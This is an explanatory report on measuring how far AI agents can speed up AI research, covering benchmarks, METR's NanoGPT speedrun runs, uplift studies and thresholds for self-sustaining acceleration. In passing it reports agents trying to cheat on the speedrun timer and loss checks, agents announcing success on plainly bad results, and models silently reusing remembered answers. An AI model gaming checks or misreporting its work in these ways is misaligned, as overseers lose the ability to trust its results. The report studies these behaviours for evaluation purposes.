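A language model then looks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and cheating brings the score down to zero. Otherwise the score depends on how the submitted model compares with the base model and with a reference model, which is a version that already has general-purpose post-training:

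score = (submitted − base) / (reference − base)

If the base model solves 20 percent of the problems, the reference model 70 percent and the agent's model 50 percent, the agent scores 0.6. A score above 1 counts as 1.

That cap can hide the cases where agents do best. In the first results from the full PostTrainBench, the best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent across the benchmarks, against 51.1 percent for the official versions. But on function calling, which means writing correct commands for other software, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent, while Google's own version reached only 67. A capped score would rate this agent the same as one that only matched Google. The comparison isn't quite fair to Google, though, because its engineers had to make one model good at many things, while the agent could concentrate on a single benchmark.

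### RE-Bench and the eight-hour crossing

The clearest early comparison is *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which gave seven research engineering tasks to both human experts and AI agents. The tasks included writing a fast kernel, running a scaling-law experiment and training GPT-2 to answer questions. Everyone started with a working solution, a machine with one to six H100s and a way to score their progress. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82 percent of attempts and matched or beat a strong solution the designers had prepared in 24 percent.

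The agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agent, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

For the 32 hours of human work, Wijk and colleagues took the best result from four people who each worked independently for eight hours. They also took the best of several attempts by the agents. This suited the agents, which submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these solutions achieved almost nothing, but occasionally one was very good. On the kernel task, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

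Trying many ideas and keeping the best works only if there is a reliable way to identify the best. RE-Bench provides a score, but in much of AI research, finding the best of 20 ideas takes an expensive experiment for each. Wijk and colleagues also point out that their tasks are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. These differences make the agents look closer to replacing researchers than they were. However, an hour of an agent's work cost far less than an expert's, so a comparison at equal cost would have favoured the agents more.

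OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) showed a similar reversal on a longer task, reproducing the results of recent machine learning papers from scratch. On a subset of three papers, OpenAI's o1 led at first, but researchers with doctoral training overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours, the researchers had scored 41.4 percent and o1 had scored 26.6 percent. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) tested a narrower task. Agents received a training script for a small language model and had to reproduce the next speed improvement that people had already found. The reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

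### What newer models can do

The task length at which AI agents and people perform equally well has since moved well beyond eight hours for at least some tasks. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. The analysis concludes that the model probably succeeds at least half the time on tasks of that length. Three tasks are too few to be confident of this, because a model that could do only a quarter of such tasks would still complete at least two out of three about 16 percent of the time.

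OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cover more kinds of work. The most realistic one uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 percent, equivalent to 32 of the 41. It did clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but fell below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" self-improvement capability. OpenAI chose debugging because a bug can waste compute and delay the test of an idea, and because finding one mostly requires searching through a lot of information. It therefore expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills.

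People score 100 percent on this test because it contains only bugs that they eventually fixed, so Astra could not have fixed more. But it could be much faster or cheaper, which may matter as much for the pace of research as fixing the last nine bugs.

Astra also did well at writing kernels for chips that OpenAI designed, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR has used the same kind of training task to compare the returns to human and AI effort. OpenAI cautions that success in such a small set-up does not show that an agent can design and run the training of a frontier model. One difference is that an agent with one H100 can keep trying after many failed runs, while a failed run at the largest scale can waste months of computing time on thousands of chips.

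Memory may also inflate some scores. OpenAI found that in a test of security skills, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw described to it, then succeeded by using a different flaw that it remembered from its training data. An agent could similarly speed up a training script by recalling a published trick. That would be useful to an AI company, but it is weak evidence that the agent could find a new trick. When Owen and Bye asked models for a new technique, as described earlier, the models' techniques fell far short of the human one.

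### Judging what to try

Much of the remaining human advantage seems to lie in deciding what to work on. Anthropic tested one part of this, choosing the next step in a research project, and found that Mythos Preview's choice beat the human one 64 percent of the time. This win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning choices were, and one human choice that avoided a wasted month could outweigh several small improvements by the model. The test also doesn't cover choosing the project itself, because it starts with one that someone has already judged worth doing.

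Judgement matters more when agents have to take a project from idea to finished paper. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra report four attempts to do this with a chain of six AI agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems as lead authors. The agents tended to fall back on familiar methods from their training data, drift from the original plan when it proved difficult, and announce success when the results were plainly bad. Four projects are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the best models have improved a lot since. The failures are informative mainly because most of them would not show up in a test that fixes the goal and scores the result automatically.

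Some of these weaknesses persist in the newest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's findings from an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biology. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited work that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing ideas. Agents can often test ideas within hours in AI research, so the results there may differ, but an agent that cannot tell a new idea from a small variation will waste experiments in any field.

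### When a test stops working

OpenAI has retired two of its earlier tests of self-improvement. Scores on one, Monorepo-Bench, had become too high to distinguish one model from the next. The other, OPQA, contained problems that no one could have solved under the test conditions, so it understated every model's ability.

OpenAI has also rebuilt MLE-bench, a 2024 collection of machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The original compared agents with the people who had entered those competitions. The revised version has 72 problems, some from 2025 and 2026, and scores each agent by its rank among strong solutions that OpenAI generates using extra computing time. These scores still separate good models from better ones, but they no longer show how the models compare with people.

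Long tasks pose a different difficulty, because someone has to measure how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks models by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length is the time an expert needs. The tasks include those from RE-Bench. METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in May 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

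Even when the human times are reliable, they come from people who are new to the task. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers, because they know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. An engineer who has worked on the same code for a year might finish an eight-hour task in much less time. Task length is also a rough guide to what a model can do. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

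### Below human level, but already useful

These problems have made it hard to agree on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below the level of its human engineers, and in September it judged the same of Mythos 5.1. But METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

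The dispute continued when Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. He also complained that such decisions rest on overall impressions, because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without first deciding what score would cross the threshold.

A model well below the level of a human researcher can still nearly double the speed of research, because researchers can give it the tasks it does well and keep the others. Models can therefore fail tests of whether they can replace a researcher long after the feedback loop has become substantial. The strength of that loop depends on how much more research people get done with models than without them.

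### Why a higher score is not a higher return

Comparing the results of an older and a newer model on the same task, with the same chips, time and scaffold, gives some information about u, the response of research effort to capability. But people often improve the scaffold at the same time as the model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by organising the agent's search for data or its training runs, without making the model more capable. A leaderboard that mixes models and scaffolds can therefore give the wrong value for u.

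The scoring formula can also make steady exponential progress look like rapidly diminishing returns. In OpenAI's small-model training test, the score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, so training takes 27.62 percent of the original time and runs about 3.6 times as fast. Suppose three successive models score 50, 75 and 87.5 percent. Training then runs at 2, 4 and 8 times the original speed, doubling with each model. But the score gains, starting from zero, are 50, 25 and 12.5 points, so k, the ratio of each gain to the one before, is 0.5.

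Every model in such a test also starts with the same unimproved code. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't measure hardening, the rate at which improvements become harder to find. In a real laboratory, if one model had already doubled the code's speed, the next would start from that faster code, with the easiest changes already made. Even if it could make that code only another 20 percent faster, it would still get full credit in the test for rediscovering everything the first model had found.

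Success on the tests may not carry over to research in general either. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Code can pass every check and still be of little use to the team that has to build on it. Cunningham and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI improves quickly at certain kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic research. Agents might then become very good at tuning kernels while a lack of new training methods held back progress.

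The main limitation of these tests is that the agents' work, such as a faster training script or a better small model, is scored but not used to build a later agent. RSI-Dojo partly addresses this by generating many post-training tasks and collecting records of agents working on them. Those records can be used to train the underlying model to do post-training better. Measuring the returns to self-improvement would still require a second round, in which the improved model does the same work for its own successor.

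## What does the NanoGPT speedrun show about returns to human and AI effort?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. To beat the record, contestants start from code that others have already improved, as researchers at an AI company do. Training took 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024 and less than a minute and a half by April 2026.

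The rules require contestants to train a model on eight H100 chips until its loss, the average error in predicting unseen text, falls to 3.28. At that level the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants can change the model's design, the low-level code and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model's numbers after each batch of text. Keller Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's public code repository, lists the records in order.

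This history provides rare data on returns to effort because the final run always uses the same eight chips, whereas AI companies' staff and computing power grew together. Two leading contributors told METR they had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

### Where the improvements came from

In April 2026 METR published a classification of the first 77 records. These came from 36 contributors and together made training 31 times as fast. A researcher went through the code changes with help from Anthropic's Claude Code and noted where each idea came from.

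| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7-fold | Switching to a faster attention library |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold | A connection pattern from computer vision |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold | Muon, a new optimizer |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total. METR also rated how hard each idea was to find. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21-fold of the progress, and deep ideas account for about 1.5-fold.

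Contestants used up the existing ideas first. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That invention was the Muon optimizer, which cut training time by 21 percent in October 2024 and was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) describes one in which an agent cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by improving how the code used the chips' memory. Another system, Station, found that the compiled code was silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but they look much like a random sample of recent human records. The speedrun's history leaves out failed attempts, so we can't tell from it how much computing each success took.

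### The price of one percent

Comparing people with agents requires knowing how much time people need to make progress. METR asked the two contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8 percent, or about 14.5 hours per percent.

METR then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the labour behind every record from the code changes and the discussion around them. This LLM judge put the figure at about 10 hours per percent for the records since January 2025. On the six records from the interviews, its total was about 37 percent lower than the contributors' own, so METR applied a correction factor of 1.58:

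10 hours × 1.58 ≈ 16 hours per 1 percent

16 hours × $150 an hour = $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500

The correction factor has a 95 percent interval of 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone means the price could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. The judge was also unreliable on individual records, estimating about 7 hours for one that had taken 40. The price is probably too low. One contributor estimated that he had spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds 28 hours to each of his 18 records, which is more than the 24 hours that the six records in the interviews took on average.

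METR was surprised that the average number of hours needed for each percent of improvement showed no upward trend as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The six individual records ranged from about 4 to 53 hours per percent. In the Jones equation, hardening means that each further percent takes more hours. If β were 1, doubling the speed would double the hours per percent, and if β were 0.5, it would raise them by 41 percent. A constant average implies a β of about zero, which would make the return to research effort, r = λ / β, enormous.

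There are good reasons not to believe this. The judge's estimates have essentially no correlation with the size of an improvement or its place in the sequence. METR argues that the judge was not just repeating one number, because its estimates varied by about 8 hours around an average of 13. But random guesses would vary too, and they would produce a steady effort per unit of improvement as long as the improvements stayed about the same size. The contributors did agree that this effort had been stable, but they also said that their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become harder to find. If so, the effort stayed stable because their growing skill offset the increasing difficulty.

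Before January 2025, a one percent improvement cost only about $200, because most ideas came from outside the contest and other people had already done the research. METR found that improvements invented for the contest took about eight times as much labour per percent as ones taken from elsewhere. Once the outside ideas ran out, the cost of a one percent improvement rose more than tenfold.

### What the agents achieved

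METR defines an expenditure horizon as the budget at which a human and an AI agent make equal progress on a problem. Below it the agent is better value, and above it the human is. With people at $2,500 per percent, the horizon is the budget x at which

agent's gain in percent = x / 2,500

In July 2026 METR reported runs with six models, all starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had up to five days and $10,000, including the cost of the chips, and could run experiments in parallel on 32 H100s. In earlier versions of the task, agents had tried to cheat, so METR put the timer and the loss calculation in files the agents could not edit.

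The agents reported their best time so far, which can improve through luck alone. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and times each with a random error of 0.3 percent, the best will typically look about 0.75 percent faster. Times also vary between machines. One contestant reran an official record of 86.10 seconds and got 86.74, a difference larger than the 0.52 seconds his own improvement saved. METR therefore did at least 40 reruns of each solution reported as an improvement.

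After this check, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had gained nothing real. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, which is a little over a second. At METR's price, a person would have needed about 16 and 24 hours for these gains. The horizons depend heavily on that price:

| Human price of 1 percent | GPT-5.5 horizon | Opus 4.8 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
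| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

At $1,000 per percent, people overtake the agents almost immediately, and GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. The break-even gain is much more stable between the middle and high prices, where Opus 4.8 breaks even after gains of about 1.3 and 1.4 percent, respectively. This gain is therefore a better guide than the dollar figure to what the agent can do.

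A company that spent up to the horizon would have saved nothing, because spending $3,300 on Opus 4.8 achieves the same as spending $3,300 on human labour. It would save the most by stopping earlier, at the point where another dollar would achieve as much if spent on people.

Some of the gains would not have been accepted as records. The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and judged about 70 percent of the ideas fit to merge. Those ideas produced only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He rejected brittle tricks such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. Without the rejected changes, the gains fall to about 0.9 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but he liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which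 GPT-5.5 had found by studying how long each training step took.

METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, because the agents always had access to many chips, and experiments accounted for around 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. A cheaper set-up would increase the saving but could not raise the horizon much. If Opus 4.8 can't get beyond 1.5 percent, its horizon at the middle price can't exceed $3,750, even if the agent costs nothing to run. To raise the horizon much further, a better set-up would have to help the agent find improvements it currently misses.

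### Why running the agent twice does not double the gain

Ten agents that each beat a person on a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily beat a person with $10,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by treating improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches, while a person can reach them all. A second robot of the same height mostly finds branches that the first has already stripped.

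Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x the money spent on people and y the money spent on agents. People find unpicked apples at a rate p per dollar, and agents find those within reach at a rate q. Then

share of apples left = h · e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) · e^(−px)

The first term covers the low apples, which people and the robot can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tree has 100 apples, that the robot can reach 30 of them, and that the rates per $1,000 are 0.1 for people and 1 for the robot.

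| Budget | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| $2,000 | 25.9 | 18.1 |
| $3,000 | 28.5 | 25.9 |
| $4,000 | 29.5 | 33.0 |
| $6,000 | 29.9 | 45.1 |

The expenditure horizon is about $3,450. An agent with $3,000 beats a person with the same budget, but spending another $3,000 on the agent yields only 1.4 more apples. The best plan is to spend about $1,350 on agents and then switch to people. The agent spending yields 22 apples, which would have cost about $2,510 in human labour.

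In the apple-picking model, an AI agent that works alone produces a one-time jump in progress, whereas in many models of AI research, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. After the jump, people remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before, until a new AI model can reach higher apples. This conflicts with the simplifying assumption that the returns to human and AI researchers diminish at the same rate.

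A self-improving robot grows taller by eating the apples. Each generation of agents picks every apple within reach, and the total harvest determines how high the next generation can reach. The process sustains itself if each extra centimetre of reach exposes enough apples to add more than one further centimetre, which means k is above one when capability is measured as reach. Whether this happens depends on how densely the apples grow just above the robot's current height. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents find relatively few easy improvements in pretraining, where it is expensive to test whether a change works at scale, and more in prompts and scaffolds. They present the self-improving version as a proof of concept and do not estimate the density.

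METR's results fit the basic model fairly well, since the agents made most of their progress early. But the newer AI models kept improving, gaining about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, whereas the basic model predicts a firm limit on an agent's gains. The basic model also assumes that human discoveries do not create new easy improvements for agents. But a new optimizer comes with settings to tune, which agents are good at, so people and agents working in turn could do better than the model predicts.

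How much an agent gains also depends on how well tuned the code already is. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a similar small training program of his own, it tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together improved the program by roughly 11 percent. METR's agents gained far less on the speedrun, where dozens of people had already tuned the code. Record 78 also included some improvements by earlier AI systems, which should shorten the measured horizons.

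### Remembered answers and small models

METR could have avoided those AI-made improvements by starting from an older record, but then the models might have known the improvements that followed it. In earlier runs from record 12, set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some from later records. GPT-5.5 used techniques very similar to three later records without mentioning where they came from. METR left these runs out of its results. It then asked the models about records after number 78, and none showed knowledge of them.

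A developer may also have trained its model on the contest itself, which is harder to rule out. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learned by trial and error on the speedrun, so such training is practical. METR does not know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has done the same. If so, the agents' scores are weaker evidence of their ability on research problems that are new to them.

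The contest's model has only 124 million parameters, which limits what either human or AI records show about frontier training. Some improvements work only at that size, while others help only at larger scales. Muon is evidence that a speedrun idea can carry over to larger models, but the maintainer thought the agents' tuning was "less useful for helping out on other models".

The contest's rapid progress also includes a lot of catching up. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay fixed, far slower than the speedrun's 31-fold gain in under two years. The speedrun also doesn't cover the search for better training data, because everyone uses the same text. The AI company Recursive notes in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that such contests suit automated research because they have clear scores and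 relatively little noise, unlike much of AI research.

### Newer models

The news site The Decoder points out in *METR introduces a new metric* that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. There are signs that newer systems can do more. In June, Wang (2026) reported that Recursive's automated system had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 3 percent. At METR's price for human labour, the same improvement would cost around $7,400, so whether the system was better value than people depends on what its runs cost.

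Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, has the best comparison of newer models. The company ran 18 models without internet access on another track of the contest, where the goal is to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. Contestants on this track can change only the optimizer and related settings. The models started from a setup that needed 3,290 steps, and the claimed result for the best human entry is 2,600.

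| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of best run | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

The runs differ in length. Two runs of the same model typically end up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so Fable 5's first-day lead over Opus 5 is within the noise, but both did much better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week. Its returns diminished, but its progress did not stall, contrary to what the simple apple-picking model predicts.

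The better models were also better at running experiments. Weaker ones often dropped an idea after a single bad result, even when their own bug had caused it. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and it saved 31 steps by returning to an old idea late in the run. Scaffolds seem to matter less than models. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Intellect's scaffold, which *Prime Agent* (2026) describes, and 2,974 with the scaffold from Kimi's developer, a difference small enough to be chance.

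Fable 5 started from a basic version and found improvements similar to ones already in the literature, so its 81.7 percent does not mean that it can do 81.7 percent of what human researchers do. METR's agents, by contrast, had to improve on the human record. Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a May 2026 test by the AI company Intology, agents recovered only 9.3 percent of human progress and used most of their computing power to tune settings.

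Agents do much better when they have access to other people's ideas. In the May experiment described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents could read human entries as they appeared. After about 10,000 runs by two agents, Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990, and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950. In the August test, GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 without internet access, though it also had much less time. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, neither improved on the baseline.

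## How much does AI speed up the people who build it, and is that enough?

In the speedrun tests, agents and people mostly worked separately. At AI companies they work together, so much of AI's effect on AI research comes through uplift, the factor by which working with AI multiplies people's output. Estimates of uplift range from slightly below 1 to about 4, and the highest estimates have the weakest evidence. For Anthropic in mid-2026, a reasonable central estimate is that AI multiplies an individual researcher's output by about 2.5, which would make research as a whole less than twice as fast.

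### Trials with random assignment

METR ran its first trial in early 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), yet the developers thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial is weak evidence about current models, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason to distrust speedups reported in surveys.

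A second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because it was missing the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers would not take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline. Of the developers surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

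METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than the trial showed. Measuring the speed-up accurately gets harder as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

A newer design avoids this by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot study that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, so nobody could pick an easier task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with a single task, and making a script run faster is the kind of easily scored work that suits agents best.

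### What people say about their own work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast. The two estimates differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day works much faster but may not produce much more value. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial well, gave the lowest estimates.

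Anthropic's figures are higher. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the dashboards. It still expects the true uplift was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the company's survey as "mostly capturing vibes", with no clear link to any definition of uplift. Answers also vary a lot between people. A forum post by wunan quotes an earlier survey of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the median was 2 and the mean was over 3, so a few people must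 have reported very large gains.

Developers in the 2025 trial believed they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed but were actually working at about 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold figure to roughly 2.8. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff, who have far more practice with agents, make the same error.

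### Eight times as much code

Code output is easier to measure than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Some of this code fixes problems that people would have left alone. In April, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But no one was going to spend that long on it, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would exaggerate their value.

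Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, worked out what eightfold code could mean for research. Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

The estimated uplift hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of ideas and analysis. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move time from coding to other work. An eightfold rise in code then means that AI has made each hour of coding perhaps 23 times as productive, and uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend almost all their time coding, each hour is only about 4 times as productive, and uplift is 3.07. The two estimates are close partly by luck, and would differ more if the rise in code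 had been much larger or smaller.

Kwa is more worried about the value of the code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for both problems leaves an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also produce some code only because it has become fun. But the estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning or analysis. Kwa settled on 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate for coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagree.

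### From faster researchers to faster research

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up research by less than 2.5 times. Redwood Research uses a rough formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast, and even the fourfold self-estimate gives only 2.1 times.

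METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a similar number using a different method. If AI assistance explains 80 percent of the rise to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The agreement is encouraging, though both numbers are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

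The 80 percent figure is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting this extra compute cuts the share of the acceleration due to AI to less than half, which would leave AI's contribution at no more than about 1.45 times.

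Tadepalli's correction is right for measuring self-sustaining acceleration, which must continue without extra chips. For predicting how fast Anthropic will progress, it makes sense to count the compute it bought because its researchers became more productive.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress to double, with AI rather than more compute as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version.

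### The 15 percent threshold

Uplift compares working with AI to working without it, not one model to the next, so none of these figures is the return to self-improvement. To convert uplift into a return, we need to know how much capability rose while uplift was growing.

Cunningham and colleagues make this conversion with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks. Acceleration is self-sustaining when r · u · v exceeds one, where r is the return to research effort, u is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and v is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point.

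They set r at 1, as described earlier, and estimate v at 6.5 from the way ECI scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect. With this value, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition becomes

1 × u × 6.5 > 1, so u > 0.15

Each ECI point therefore has to add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

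Cunningham and colleagues then compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They treat the uplift from the older model as roughly nothing, and take the staff's fourfold estimate as the uplift now. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gives

u = ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent per point. The product of the three factors is 0.56, well short of one. On these numbers, the loop makes progress faster but cannot keep it accelerating without more staff or chips.

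The starting point has little effect on u. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet slowed people down by as much as METR's first trial suggests, u rises only to about 10 percent. The end point is slightly mismatched, because the staff rated Mythos Preview but the 16-point gap is measured to Opus 4.8. Even so, with the fourfold uplift, u would reach the threshold only if the gap between the old and new models were as small as 9 points. With a 16-point gap, the uplift would have to be almost twelvefold.

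### Changing the inputs

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose", so the calculations from here on use the same formula with other inputs. These calculations are not in the paper.

A lower uplift puts u further below the threshold. Twofold uplift over 16 points gives a u of about 4 percent per point, and 1.4-fold uplift, the low end of METR's survey, gives 2 percent. Even if eight times as much code meant eight times as much research, u would be 13 percent, still below the threshold.

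The conclusion is much more sensitive to r. The estimates described earlier put growth in algorithmic efficiency at threefold to tenfold a year or more. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort triples, r is ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1, and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so fourfold uplift is enough.

| Efficiency growth per year | Effort growth per year | r | Threshold per ECI point | Product, fourfold uplift | Product, twofold uplift |
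|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
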